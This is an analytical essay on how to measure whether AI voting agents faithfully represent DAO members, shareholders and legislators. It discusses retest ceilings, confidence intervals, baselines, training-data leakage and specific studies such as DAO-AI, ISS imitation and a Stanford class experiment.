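If a member would answer differently on being asked again, no agent can match her every time, and 80% may be a better score than it looks. Park and colleagues repeated their survey after two weeks and found that people gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Their original plan was to divide by this retest consistency:

normalised accuracy = agreement with the member / the member's agreement with herself

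Their best simulation without further training matched 72.8% of answers, which gives a ratio of about 0.92. They print the two percentages side by side in the main text of the current version, revised in 2026, and put the ratio in the supplement because they consider this clearer.

It is also less misleading than the ratio, which doesn't correct for base rates. Giving everybody the most common answer to each question matches 59.3% of answers, and dividing by 79.5% turns this into an impressive-looking 0.75. Ratios are also unstable when the denominator is small. For personality traits, the same simulation's answers correlated 0.86 with people's own, and people's two rounds of answers correlated 0.95. Dividing the first by the second gives about 0.91, but the published figure is 1.00, presumably because it averages a separate ratio for each person and a few very inconsistent people have very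 large ratios.

The bigger problem is that retest consistency isn't really a ceiling. Suppose a member has a settled view on every yes-or-no proposal, but each time she answers there is a probability e that she slips, perhaps by misreading the question. Her two answers agree if she slips neither time or both times, so her retest consistency r is

r = (1 − e)² + e²

If she repeats herself 80% of the time, e is about 0.11. An agent that knew her settled view would match her whenever she didn't slip, which is 1 − e, or about 89% of the time. In general,

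highest possible agreement = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

An agent can match a member's answers more often than she repeats them herself, because a retest compares two unreliable answers, whereas a test of the agent compares one unreliable answer with a steady one. Agents can be very steady; when Park and colleagues ran the combined interview-and-survey simulation twice, it gave the same answer 95% of the time.

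The 89% ceiling assumes that she is equally likely to slip on every proposal. Suppose instead that she has firm views on 60% of proposals and effectively tosses a coin on the rest. She would still repeat herself 80% of the time, but no agent could expect to match more than 80% of her votes. A retest rate of 80% is therefore consistent with a ceiling anywhere between 80% and 89%. Asking her a third time would not narrow this range, because in both cases she would give the same answer all three times on 70% of proposals. A fourth round would begin to separate the cases, since she would give the same answer every time on 62% of proposals if slips are equally likely and on 65% if she tosses a coin on some, but few members would put up with voting four times on the same proposals.

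In the survey, people repeated their answers to yes-or-no questions 88.4% of the time, so a simulation could match at most about 94% of the answers. The simulation matched 83.8%, which is 95% of the repeat rate but only 89% of that maximum.

Spearman's correction adjusts a correlation for inconsistency in each side's answers by dividing it by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. On questions with ordered answers, the simulation's correlation with people was 0.64, people's correlation with themselves was 0.76, and the simulation's with itself was about 0.99, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.74. Dividing by 0.76 directly would have given 0.84, which is too high for the same reason as before. Park and colleagues point out that no such correction exists for plain accuracy.

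Memory can have the opposite effect. If a member slips, then remembers her answer and repeats it two weeks later, the slip counts as consistency in the retest. This may have happened in the survey. For 108 of 131 questions, people's two-week consistency was higher than the reliability that Hout and Hastings had estimated from interviews two years apart, using a method that separates real changes of mind from error. Park and colleagues think some people remembered their earlier answers, or that answering online made a difference, and they therefore call their retest a demanding benchmark, although it is lenient under the slips model. A retest rate is useful context for an agreement rate, but I would not trust a claim that an agent has reached "92% of human accuracy".

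### Ten out of ten

Most members have few votes to test with. If an agent matches ten out of ten, its agreement rate is 100%, but an agent that is right 80% of the time would also manage this about once in nine tries. A confidence interval shows which true rates are compatible with the result. The simplest formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which is absurd. Wilson's formula behaves better for small tests:

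(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed agreement rate, n is the number of votes, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Ten matches out of ten give an interval from about 72% to 100%. A perfect score is even weaker evidence when most of the member's votes go the same way. If the member votes For 90% of the time, an agent that always votes For has a 35% chance of matching ten votes in a row.

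With a hundred votes, the estimates are better but still imprecise. The intervals are 83% to 94% for the agent that always votes For and 77% to 91% for the one that reads. Since both agents voted on the same proposals, a fairer comparison uses only the 21 on which they differ. The agent that always votes For agreed with the member on 13 of these, and the one that reads agreed with her on 8. If both were equally likely to agree with her overall, a split at least this uneven would still occur 38% of the time. So the agreement rates in the worked example don't establish which agent agrees with her more often.

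Accuracy on the rarer kind of vote takes the most data to measure. The agent matched 8 of 10 Against votes, which gives an interval from 49% to 94%. To show that it recognises at least 90% of the member's Against votes, it would have to match 35 out of 35. If she opposes one proposal in ten, she would have to vote on about 350 proposals to cast that many Against votes. The *DAO-AI* dataset contains 349 proposals from Arbitrum and 107 from Uniswap, so a Uniswap member who voted on all 107 would have fewer than a third of the votes needed.

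Testers can speed this up by asking her about extra proposals she is likely to oppose. They must then report the For and Against results separately, or weight them to match her usual proportions, because the raw agreement rate no longer reflects an ordinary year of voting. Wilson's formula also treats the votes as independent. A tester may learn little more from ten grants in the same funding round that all raise the same question than from one of them.

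### Averages over members

Pooling the votes of many members solves the problem of small numbers, but the result describes the whole system, not any one agent. Suppose a DAO tests 100 agents, and 90 of them match their members on 95% of votes while the other 10 match theirs on 50%, no better than a coin toss. The average is 90.5%, the same as if every agent had scored 90.5%, so it gives the 10 members with bad agents no reason to suspect a problem.

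Testers should publish the spread of scores, for example the share of agents below 80%. Some low scores will be bad luck. If every agent truly matched its member 90% of the time and each test had 20 votes, about 43 in every 1,000 agents would still score 75% or less. Testers can find out which agents are really bad by testing the low scorers again on new votes.

Researchers more often compare groups. Gudiño-Rosero found that all six of his language models, from 2023 and 2024, predicted liberals' choices better than conservatives' or centrists', even after he balanced the groups in the training data. In the survey by Park and colleagues, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups was 5.2 percentage points for the combined simulation. People's own consistency varied by the same amount between groups, so part of such a gap may arise because some groups answer less consistently.

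Group comparisons matter, but they miss most of the variation between individuals. Ideology explained only about 8% of the individual differences in accuracy in that survey. Some of the rest is chance, but even if average accuracy were equal for liberals and conservatives, many people in both groups could still be badly represented.

The average also depends on whether testers count people or tokens. On the close votes in *DAO-AI*, the agent's choice agreed with 67% of voters on average but with only 45% of the voting power.

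### What to compare the score with

An agreement rate means little unless we know how simpler methods would have scored on the same votes. Every test should report at least four such baselines.

The simplest baseline is to always vote For. Testers should report its agreement rate even if they also report kappa, because it immediately shows readers how much agreement an agent can reach without knowing anything about the member. Random guessing can't replace this baseline because it scored only 35% in the survey, and almost any method looks good by comparison.

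A harder baseline to beat predicts that the member will vote as most other members did on each proposal. In a small group, testers have to exclude the member's own vote when they work out the majority. This baseline scored 59.3% in the survey, and a model given a demographic profile did only slightly better, at 60.4%. An agent that fails to beat the baseline might still be useful, since nobody knows the majority's vote until voting closes. Testers should also separately check the votes on which the member broke with the majority, where the baseline scores zero. Those votes aren't a sufficient test on their own, because on two-option votes an agent that always opposed the majority would get them all right.

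An agent's score can also be compared with what the member's party or demographic group alone would predict. Gudiño-Rosero used what he calls a bundle rule, which predicts that a left-wing Brazilian always prefers proposals from Lula's programme and a conservative always prefers Bolsonaro's. His language models beat it in 21 of 24 comparisons. The rule makes no prediction when both proposals come from the same candidate, and there the models were right 65% to 77% of the time, so they had captured more than party loyalty. Testers who have other members' answers to the same questions can build a much stronger baseline. Park and colleagues trained an ordinary statistical model on such answers, along with each person's demographics and replies to other questions. It scored 72.6%, almost exactly the same as their simulation with the full interview and survey.

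The last baseline is the same language model given no information about the member. Language models have default positions, as Fulay and colleagues found, and an agent can agree with its member just because she shares them. Park and colleagues made this comparison for 200 people. The simulation with a demographic profile gave the same answer as the baseline 75% of the time, but matched the person only 61% of the time. The simulation with the interview and survey matched the baseline 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. When it differed from the baseline, it matched the person in 67% of cases. On a vote with two options, exactly one of the agent and the baseline matches the member whenever they disagree, so information about the member improves the agent's votes only if the agent matches her in more than half of those disagreements.

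## Can records of past votes test an agent?

DAOs and parliaments publish how each member voted, often for years of proposals, so a tester can compare an agent with thousands of real choices without asking anyone to vote again. But because these votes are public, the agent may already have had access to them, and members often vote after seeing how others voted. The largest test of a voting agent so far also compared it with vote outcomes, which can differ from what a particular member chose.

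### Building a test from old votes

Many of the records of past DAO votes are on Snapshot, a website where members can vote without the fees of voting directly on a blockchain. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, analysed about 51 million Snapshot votes on 127,281 proposals from October 2020 to November 2023. They first had to discard another 96,479 proposals, 43% of the original set.

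The tester starts by choosing members with long records, because the tester needs some votes to build the agent and others to test it. Say one member has voted on 160 proposals since 2022. Snapshot identifies her only by a blockchain address, so the tester should check that the address belongs to one person voting for herself, rather than to a company or a delegate who votes on behalf of hundreds of other holders.

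Next, the tester splits the member's votes by date, giving the agent the first 120 and holding out the last 40. A random split would make the test too easy, because the agent could use later votes to guess earlier ones. For example, if the member voted in 2025 to renew a grant, she probably voted in 2024 to start it.

*The AI Proxy Advisor* (Bakker, Couvert and colleagues, 2026) predicts how share prices react to shareholder votes. It retrains its models each year on everything up to that point, which it calls a walk-forward approach. A personal agent could be tested the same way, one vote at a time. It would predict a member's 121st vote from her first 120, then add her real vote to its material and predict the 122nd. This is closer to how a member would use an agent, since she could correct it as she went along.

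For each held-out vote, the tester has to reconstruct what was known when voting opened. The agent gets the proposal as it stood that day and the forum comments posted by then. It must not see later proposals that mention the result. The agent votes once on each of the 40 proposals, and the tester compares its score with the baselines from the previous section. If the builder rewrites the agent's instructions after seeing the score, those 40 votes have been used to develop the agent, so the next test needs different held-out votes.

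Repetitive proposals need care even when the records are split by date. In the dataset Capponi and colleagues used for *DAO-AI*, 23% of proposals adjust liquidity settings, and an agent may get many of these right by repeating the member's last vote on a similar one. This is allowed, but the tester should report such proposals separately because they show little about how the agent would handle a new question.

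### Results the model has already seen

A language model trained on text from 2025 may have read the result of a 2023 vote, along with a forum post in which the member explained her choice. Splitting her votes by date doesn't help, because the model learned this before the tester gave it anything. (Bakker and colleagues avoid the problem because their statistical models learn only from the data they supply.)

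The usual remedy is to test on votes held after the model's training data end. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament with Large Language Models*, chose Llama 3 because its stated cutoff comes before the first vote in their data, on 16 January 2024. They acknowledge that they can't verify the cutoff, and that the training data may include coverage of votes on similar proposals. The remedy also leaves few votes to test with. A newly released model may have only a few months of votes after its cutoff. An older model has more, but members would no longer be using it.

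Another approach is to tell the model to ignore later information. In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther (2026) had Llama 3.3 give advice on shareholder proposals from 2009 to 2021, all years older than the model. They told it to use only information available before the date of each company's proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before the meeting. This instruction is weak protection on its own, because a model can't reliably separate information by date. They also removed the names of all organisations from the text, and the results stayed similar. This is better evidence that the advice didn't depend on later information, although the model might still recognise an unusual proposal from its arguments.

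Lee and Souther add that the recommendations they were trying to match, from the proxy adviser ISS, are behind a paywall. This is only partly reassuring, because much of the information is available indirectly. Bakker and colleagues used ISS recommendations that another researcher had inferred from funds' public voting records.

Testers can look for memorised votes by giving the model a member's name and nothing else about her. When Kreutner and colleagues did this with the smaller version of Llama 3, it scored only slightly better than it would have by always answering For. The model had evidently memorised few of these politicians' votes, but the larger version may have memorised more.

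The cleanest solution is to test the agent on new proposals instead of old votes. The agent votes on each proposal before voting opens, the tester stores its choice, and the member later votes as usual. Her vote can't leak to the agent because she hasn't cast it yet. But if she votes on 40 proposals a year, collecting 40 comparisons takes a year.

### Votes that follow other votes

By default, Snapshot shows the proposal author's identity, every vote cast so far and the running tally while voting is open. An agent that reads the page on the last day can pick the leading option and agree with most members most of the time. The tester can prevent this by giving the agent only information from before voting opened.

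The member saw the tally too, and it may have influenced her. Balietti and colleagues cite research showing that late voters are more likely to support the leading option. If she voted for that option against her own inclination, an agent will score better by predicting that she would follow the crowd than by predicting her inclination. Nobody can recover the vote she would have cast without seeing the tally, but the tester can score the agent separately on her early and late votes and trust the early results more. A later section discusses whether past votes show what members really wanted.

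Approving options receive about 80% of the voting power on Snapshot. On Compound, a lending service run by a DAO, proposals get 88.6% support on average, and half get at least 97.7%, according to a study that Balietti and colleagues cite. Support is probably this high partly because members discuss proposals in forums first and authors drop the unpopular ones. Because approval is so common, testers should correct agents' scores for base rates and look for proposals that divided the members and for members who were sometimes on the losing side.

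Options that a proposal's author voted for receive even more support. Their share of voting power is 58.8 percentage points higher than that of otherwise similar options, partly because authors hold tokens themselves. On proposals where the author voted, the advantage is 45.6 points, and it falls to 29.7 when Balietti and colleagues remove the author's own voting power. They stress that these are associations. Members may follow the author, or the author may have proposed what most members already wanted.

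In either case, a rule that votes with the author could score well without using any information about the member. The baselines should include this rule and one that copies the largest holder who voted before she did. If an agent can't beat both, its score doesn't show that it represents her views. Large DAOs are probably better for testing, because the author's advantage is only 27 to 33 points in the largest financial ones.

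Members with long records are also unusual. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) points out that most token holders don't vote at all. Someone with 160 votes probably follows the forum and has written there, which gives the agent a lot of evidence about her views. Testers can give the agent only that member's first five votes and see how far its score falls. This imitates a member with a short record, but it can't show whether inactive members have less settled opinions. To find that out, testers would have to recruit inactive members and ask them to vote privately on a set of proposals.

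### DAO-AI

The eight DAOs that Capponi and colleagues studied are mostly in decentralised finance, and Balancer, Aura and Aave supplied 72% of the 3,383 proposals. The voting agent used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that is now outdated, with four tools for collecting data:

- The Snapshot tool fetched the proposal, its options and the individual votes.
- The forum tool measured how positive the discussion was and whether it favoured the proposal.
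- The voting-dynamics tool tracked which option led in each quarter of the voting period and when large blocks of votes arrived.
- The market tool compared the token's price, and the money deposited in the service, in the three days before and after the outcome.

The model combined this material, picked one option and gave its reasons. It was instructed to choose whatever would "maximize the organization's long-term growth", so it was closer to a trustee for the whole DAO than to any one member's personal agent.

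Capponi and colleagues measured agreement by tokens and by voters. For proposal p, these are

Aₚ = Σᵢ wᵢₚ · 1{voteᵢₚ = AIₚ} / Tₚ

Hₚ = Σᵢ 1{voteᵢₚ = AIₚ} / Nₚ

Here wᵢₚ is voter i's voting power, Tₚ is the total voting power cast and Nₚ is the number of voters. The expression 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. So Aₚ is the share of voting power that went to the agent's choice, and Hₚ is the share of voters who chose it. Both average 0.91.

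They scored each human voter by how often she chose the winning option:

Âᵢ = (1/|Pᵢ|) · Σₚ 1{voteᵢₚ = finalₚ}

where Pᵢ is the set of proposals she voted on and finalₚ is the winner. A second version weights each proposal by her voting power. Among people who had voted at least five times, Âᵢ averaged 76.6%, while the agent picked the winner 92.5% of the time.

The agent's percentage is an average over proposals, while the human percentage is an average over people, which gives more weight to proposals with many voters. Suppose the same ten people vote unanimously on nine routine proposals, and 1,000 other people vote on one controversial proposal, which passes by 600 votes to 400. An agent that always picks the winner scores 100%. The winning side averages 96% of the vote per proposal, but the average person backed the winner about 60% of the time. Counting only people with at least five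 votes reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

The same paper gives human and AI agreement for four types of proposal, which allows a fairer comparison. Weighted by the number of proposals of each type, human agreement is about 88%, so the gap shrinks from 16 points to about 4. Elsewhere, the paper gives an average alignment of 0.912 for the agent and 0.908 for humans, which is almost no gap.

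The results for close votes have another problem. On these 156 proposals, the agent's choice received 45.3% of the voting power on average and the winner received 37.4%, which should be impossible if the winner is the option with the most voting power. Perhaps some proposals failed for lack of a quorum even though most voters supported them, or perhaps the data contain errors. I would not rely much on the 54.2% agreement reported for these votes.

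### Did the agent see the answer?

In the main run, the agent voted at the final stage of voting, and it is not clear that it saw only information from before the close. The instructions exclude forum comments posted after voting ended, but the published prompts set no such limit for votes or prices. Some of the voting-dynamics measures are defined in terms of the winner. One divides the largest single jump in votes by the winner's total voting power, and another measures how much of the later voting power went to the winner. Nobody can calculate these properly until the vote is over, unless "winner" means the option that was leading at the time.

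The market data extend three days past the outcome. This is harmless for earlier proposals, which the agent studied for lessons. But it would be a leak if the agent saw the data for the proposal it was voting on, and the description of the system doesn't rule that out.

The voting data seem to have made little difference. Capponi and colleagues also ran the agent with only the information available at the start of each vote, such as the proposal's text, the author's reputation and similar past proposals. It picked the winner 91.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% in the main run. Adding the voting data changed its choice on 134 proposals, for a net gain of about 26 correct answers. So the running tally can't explain the high score. The model might have remembered outcomes from its training data, and the paper doesn't rule this out because it doesn't separate votes held before the model's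 training ended from later ones.

Lopsided votes are the more obvious explanation. Capponi and colleagues don't report how an agent that always approved would have scored. Balietti and colleagues cite acceptance rates of about 75% to 90% on three early DAO platforms. If the eight DAOs were similar, an agent that always approved could have scored close to 92.5%.

The paper also examines whether the agent's choices were good for the DAOs. Token prices rose after 46% to 52% of the decisions it endorsed in three of the four types of proposal, and after 32% in the smallest type. For the DAOs' own decisions, the range was 46% to 48%. Since the agent and the DAOs agreed on most proposals, the two sets of decisions are nearly the same, and one would expect similar results even from a bad agent.

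*Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, says the findings suggest that language models "can already approximate median voter behaviour", but the findings don't support this. In the main run, the agent could see how people were voting, but its instructions were to make an independent choice for the DAO's long-term growth, not to vote as the median voter would. Also, when nearly everyone votes the same way, an agent can agree with the median voter without knowing anything about that voter.

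The formulas make it clear why this is no test of faithfulness. The agent's vote, AIₚ, depends only on the proposal, so every member gets the same one. A faithfulness test on the same data would give each member an agent of her own and calculate

Fᵢ = (1/|Kᵢ|) · Σₚ 1{AIᵢₚ = voteᵢₚ}

where Kᵢ is her set of held-out votes and AIᵢₚ is the vote her own agent cast. The outcome doesn't appear in this formula at all.

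### Imitating ISS and predicting share prices

ISS publishes a written policy and has issued recommendations on thousands of proposals. Although it is a firm, this is the kind of record a tester would ideally have for a member. The tester can measure how often an agent that follows the policy makes the same recommendations as ISS.

In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, Hall wrote ISS's principles into a prompt and gave Claude Sonnet 4 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right prompt, the model agreed with ISS on over 90% of them. Small changes in wording, such as emphasising "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability", noticeably changed the agreement rate.

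The result is encouraging but weak. To exceed 90%, the agent had to match at least 32 of the 35, and the 95% interval for 32 matches runs from 78% to 97%. Hall doesn't say how many of the proposals ISS supported. He also seems to have chosen the prompt using the same proposals he scored it on, which would make the score too high by an unknown amount. The proposals came from public sources, so the model may have known some of ISS's positions from its training.

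Lee and Souther ran a much larger test with ISS's recommendations as the yardstick. They gave Llama 3.3 the text of 5,185 shareholder proposals, with the sponsor's supporting statement and the company's reply. It matched ISS on 71.7%. ISS supported 74.1% of the proposals, so always answering For would have done better. The published percentages are enough to work out roughly what happened:

| | ISS For | ISS Against |
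|---|---|---|
| AI For | 3,439 | about 1,063 |
| AI Against | about 403 | 280 |

The model matched 90% of ISS's For recommendations but only 21% of its Against recommendations. Kappa was about 0.12, so there was little agreement beyond chance.

The agreement rate rose to 75.0% when the model could also read the relevant ISS guideline. This figure leaves out 619 proposals that had no guideline, which ISS generally opposed. Even if ISS supported half of them, always answering For would have matched ISS on about 77% of the remaining 4,566. So the model still agreed with ISS less often than a fixed answer would have, although it may have recognised more of the proposals that ISS opposed.

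The choice of model mattered more than the wording of the prompt. Stricter instructions to follow the guideline raised agreement to 76.4%, and calling the model a fund manager instead of a proxy adviser lowered it to 72.2%. Without the guidelines, Alibaba's newer Qwen3 matched ISS on only 31.7% of proposals, so reversing its recommendations would have matched ISS on 68%. With the guidelines, it reached 66.3%.

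ISS itself caused some of the disagreement. In several early years, it opposed proposals that it should have supported without exception under its own guidelines. By 2021, nearly 45% of its guidelines committed it only to deciding case by case, and the model did worst on these. An agent would have to guess just as much if its member described her views in similarly vague terms.

Lee and Souther's final aim was to look for signs that companies influence ISS's recommendations, and for that they needed an impartial reading of ISS's policy. They also compared the AI's advice with how shareholders voted. Among proposals that ISS supported, those the AI also supported received 40% of the votes on average, and those the AI opposed received 34%. The advice therefore carries some information about shareholders as a group, but the comparison doesn't include any individual shareholder's votes.

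Bakker and colleagues judged votes by their effect on company value. They trained statistical models to predict how a company's share price would move, beyond what the wider market would explain, in the three days around a vote. For each proposal, the models predicted the return if it passed and if it failed, and recommended the outcome with the higher return. The final test covered votes from 2020 to 2024, with particular attention to close ones, because investors can't easily predict their results.

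The actual outcome matched the AI's recommendation 53% of the time, and returns were about one percentage point higher when it did than when it didn't. The disagreements are the main finding, because they are supposed to show where shareholders voted against their own financial interests, so 53% isn't the terrible score it would be in a test of faithfulness. The system acts as a trustee, using a single measure of what is good for its members. Bakker and colleagues don't tell shareholders to follow its recommendations, since shareholders may care about more than money.

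### Predicting individual legislators

The closest thing to a benchmark of individual voters comes from parliaments, where roll-call votes record each member's name and choice. Kreutner and colleagues used 27,770 votes by 710 members of the European Parliament on 47 proposals in 2024. They gave a language model each member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European political group, along with speeches from the debate in random order and without the speakers' names. The model then answered "for", "against" or "abstain" as that member. It saw none of the member's earlier votes, so the study tests how well a model can predict votes from a short public description.

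The larger Llama 3 scored 0.793 on weighted F1, compared with 0.666 for always voting For. These are not agreement rates. Weighted F1 calculates a separate F1 score for each option and weights it by how common the option is. Members voted For about 77% of the time, so a fixed For gets

0.77 × (2 × 0.77) / (1 + 0.77) ≈ 0.67

while agreeing with 77% of votes. The model improved on the fixed answer, but the gap is hard to translate into votes. It also almost never predicted an abstention. Kreutner and colleagues suggest that politicians may abstain when their national party and European group disagree, a conflict with real consequences for their careers but none for the model.

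Most of the improvement came from adding the member's national party. With only a name, the smaller Llama 3 scored 0.681. Adding the party raised this to 0.722, and adding everything else raised it only to 0.728. In EuroParlVote, a benchmark described in *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), members voted with the majority of their European group 95.3% of the time. An agent could therefore score very well by working out the group's position and still be useless on the few votes where the member rebelled.

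Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, used politicians' Twitter posts to predict their votes on 13 bills. For each bill, they wrote 20 questions and had a language model answer as each politician, drawing on the most relevant of that person's earlier posts. They then placed the politicians on a map, with those who had similar answers close together, and predicted each vote from the known votes of the nearest colleagues. The median accuracy was 87%, compared with 62% when they made the map from the real posts alone.

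This method needs other members' votes on the same bill, which a personal agent would not have before voting opened. On some bills it also did worse than assuming that everyone follows the party. But Helm and colleagues also looked specifically for rebels, and DAO testers could do the same. On four bills that went from the House to the Senate, senators were more likely to break with their party if their answers resembled those of a House rebel from the same party.

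Nobody seems to have published a similar benchmark for individual DAO voters. *Fairness in Token Delegation* comes fairly close, since it uses past votes and forum discussions to measure how well token holders' interests match those of their delegates, but the delegates are people. Snapshot has more than enough voting records to run a similar test on AI agents. I expect scores would be lower than in parliaments, because DAO members don't belong to parties that make most of their votes predictable.

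## How well do agents predict the votes of the people who instruct them?

The most direct test so far took place in a Stanford class of thirty undergraduates. *Training AI to Govern for Us*, by Hall, Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew, reports that the students trained agents by talking to them, and that the agents then matched 62% of their students' votes on average. Larger studies have produced higher scores, but nobody in them instructed an agent. Instead, a language model predicted a person's answers from information about her. These studies are still useful here because some compare different kinds of information, which the class was too small to do.

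### Ten shareholder proposals

Before the class, every student voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals in a survey. Hall and his colleagues said only that they were collecting preferences, so the students had no reason to choose votes that an agent could easily copy. The students also voted before seeing what any agent would do.

In class, each student discussed her voting philosophy with an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The software saved her answers in a file and added the whole file to the model's instructions. The agents then voted on the ten proposals from the survey.

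Hall had expected the students to read proposals to Claude and say yes or no, but several invented their own methods. One student began with a paragraph about labour, gender and inequality. After about twenty questions, she noticed that the agent kept returning to subjects the paragraph already covered. She asked it for ten quick questions that it predicted she would find hard, and it moved on to gun control and healthcare. Her agent later matched all ten of her votes.

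The only other perfect score went to a student who answered a few questions and then told Claude to ask about his values and challenge his replies. The session turned into a debate, and Claude occasionally summarised his views for him to react to.

Another student answered only five questions, but he wrote each answer as a general rule, explaining how to decide similar questions, which evidence to use and when the rule didn't apply. For example, his rule on emissions also covered deforestation, but not ESG (environmental, social and governance criteria), which he wanted the agent to treat separately.

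A fourth student let Claude choose all the questions. After ten, he asked what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on subjects they hadn't discussed. Claude correctly said that he wanted transparency and didn't want to restrict anything, although he had never told it so. A fifth student skipped the questions and had Claude write her a "constitution" based on the newsletters she reads. Hall and his colleagues don't give scores for the last three students.

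### What the perfect scores show

Hall and his colleagues think the two successful students may have found good ways to train an agent, by concentrating on hard questions and by debating the answers. They put the odds of two perfect scores at about 1 in 4,600 if the agents had been flipping coins. The odds depend on the number of agents, which they don't state. The odds of at least two perfect scores would be about 1 in 2,500 with 30 agents and about 1 in 4,600 with 22, so they probably didn't score an agent for every student.

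The average agent did better than a coin flip, so coin flips are also the wrong comparison. An agent that matches 62% of votes has a probability of 0.62¹⁰, or about 0.8%, of matching ten in a row. With 22 such agents, the probability of two or more perfect scores is about 1.5%, and with 30 it is 2.6%. These probabilities are low, so the agents probably weren't all equally good, but the differences between them needn't have been large. If half of the 22 agents matched 74% of votes and the other half matched 50%, the average would still be 62%, and the probability of two or more perfect scores would be about 10%.

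Some of these differences may have come from the students rather than their methods. A student who cares about labour and inequality might support nearly every shareholder proposal on those subjects, and Claude could have learned most of what it needed from her opening paragraph. A student with no firm opinion on half the proposals would be hard to represent whatever method he used. Hall and his colleagues say that on many issues they themselves "were not sure what" they thought.

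They plan to repeat the test, ideally assigning the methods at random. If debating raised agreement from 62% to 72%, they would need about 340 votes per method to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. That means 34 students per method if each votes on ten proposals, and more if the proposals resemble one another.

The 62% average is also uncertain. For 220 votes, the 95% interval is about 55% to 68%, and even that is too narrow because all the students voted on the same ten proposals. More importantly, Hall and his colleagues compare the average only with random guessing. If the students voted yes 62% of the time, an agent that always voted yes would have done just as well. The researchers later chose the three most divisive proposals for a simulated legislature, so opinion on the other seven must have been less evenly split. An agent that voted with the class majority would therefore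 have beaten 50%. The experiment doesn't yet show that the conversations taught the agents anything about individual students.

### Predictions from demographics

Several studies give the model only a short description of the person. The best-known one about policy proposals used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers on a website called Brazucracia saw two proposals at a time from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro and picked the one they preferred. One choice was between investing in clean energy and strengthening a scheme for subsidised pharmacies. In total, 267 people made 8,719 choices, about 33 each, from a set of 67 proposals.

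*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) used these choices to test six language models. Gudiño-Rosero reprinted the study in his 2026 thesis. The models are now mainly of historical interest. Before fine-tuning, they always chose whichever proposal came first. Even after fine-tuning, swapping the order of the two proposals sometimes changed a model's answer in more than 30% of cases.

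The researchers trained the models on half of the people and tested them on the other half. Each training example described a person, such as a 26-year-old liberal man with a master's degree who lives in Rio de Janeiro, and gave one of that person's choices. In the test, the models read descriptions of the other people and predicted their choices. Meta's LLaMA-2 was right 77% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon were right 69% to 70% of the time.

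The models also beat the bundle rule, which predicts votes from party loyalty alone. When left-wing volunteers chose between a proposal in Lula's programme and one outside it, the rule predicted their choice correctly 71% of the time, and every model did so at least 80% of the time.

These predictions weren't very personal, though. The descriptions contained none of the person's own earlier choices, so two liberal men of the same age and education in the same city would get identical predictions, however much they disagreed. The models could also learn which proposals were popular, because each proposal appeared about 130 times in the training half. Without a baseline that always picks the proposal chosen more often in the training half, we can't tell how much of the 77% reflects knowledge about the individual. The bundle rule can't serve as that baseline because it ignores popularity.

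All six models predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education more accurately than those without one. Three were slightly better with younger people. Some did better with women and others with men.

The models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. Gudiño-Rosero measures a proposal's support by its win rate:

Wᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ / Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ)

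Here wᵢⱼ is the number of times people chose proposal i over proposal j. He then checks how well the win rates in a small sample track those among all 267 people, using R², the square of the correlation between them. A random sample of 5%, or about 13 people, had an R² of roughly 30%. Adding a model's predictions for about 50 more people raised R² to roughly 75%. When the sample contained a quarter of the people, the predictions added only 7 to 10 points.

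A group estimate can be accurate even if many of the individual predictions are wrong, because the errors partly cancel out. Leaving out some demographic details made little difference to the estimates, which suggests that the models relied a good deal on what people in general liked. The estimates improved even more when the model had some of the same people's choices. Gudiño-Rosero suspects this is because a person's own choices add information that her demographics lack, but he measured the improvement only for the group.

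Demographics predict votes better when people choose between two parties. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B predict the votes that Americans reported in the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. Given each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics, the models predicted about 85% of the votes correctly. A rule that liberals vote for Democrats and conservatives for Republicans would presumably do well too, but there is no such rule for votes on a DAO's grants or a company's executive pay.

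Despite the 85% accuracy, the predicted vote shares of some groups were also off by 10 points or more. Suppose a group of 100 voters is evenly split between Republicans and Democrats, and the model predicts 85 of them correctly. If it mistakes 13 Republicans for Democrats and two Democrats for Republicans, it will predict 61 Democratic votes instead of 50.

Qi and colleagues ran the models several times and took the majority answer, but this didn't help because the models repeated the same mistakes. Telling a model to be fair could double the error for a group. Removing information from the profile sometimes worked better. Without gender, the largest error for a gender group fell by 42% with Claude and 22% with Llama, and accuracy didn't drop. Removing education also helped Claude, but removing race raised the average error for racial groups by more than 40%. A builder therefore can't assume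 that deleting every demographic detail will make an agent fairer, or that keeping them all will make it more faithful.

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) comes closer to how voters might use an advisory agent. It compared a language model's advice to German voters with a formula that matches voters to parties on the issues they care about most. The two chose the same party for just under 70% of voters, which is a better result than it would be for yes-or-no votes because Germany has more than two parties. However, the model recommended the far-right AfD much more often than the formula did, and hardly ever recommended the left-wing parties Die Linke and BSW. Voters might not choose the party the formula picks for them, so the 70% doesn't measure how often an agent agrees with its members.

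### Interviews and survey answers

Park and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much a model's predictions improve with more information about a person. In the summer of 2024, their participants each spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer, which asked about their life stories and their views on social issues and made up follow-up questions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and opinion, and a personality questionnaire. They also played economic games for real money.

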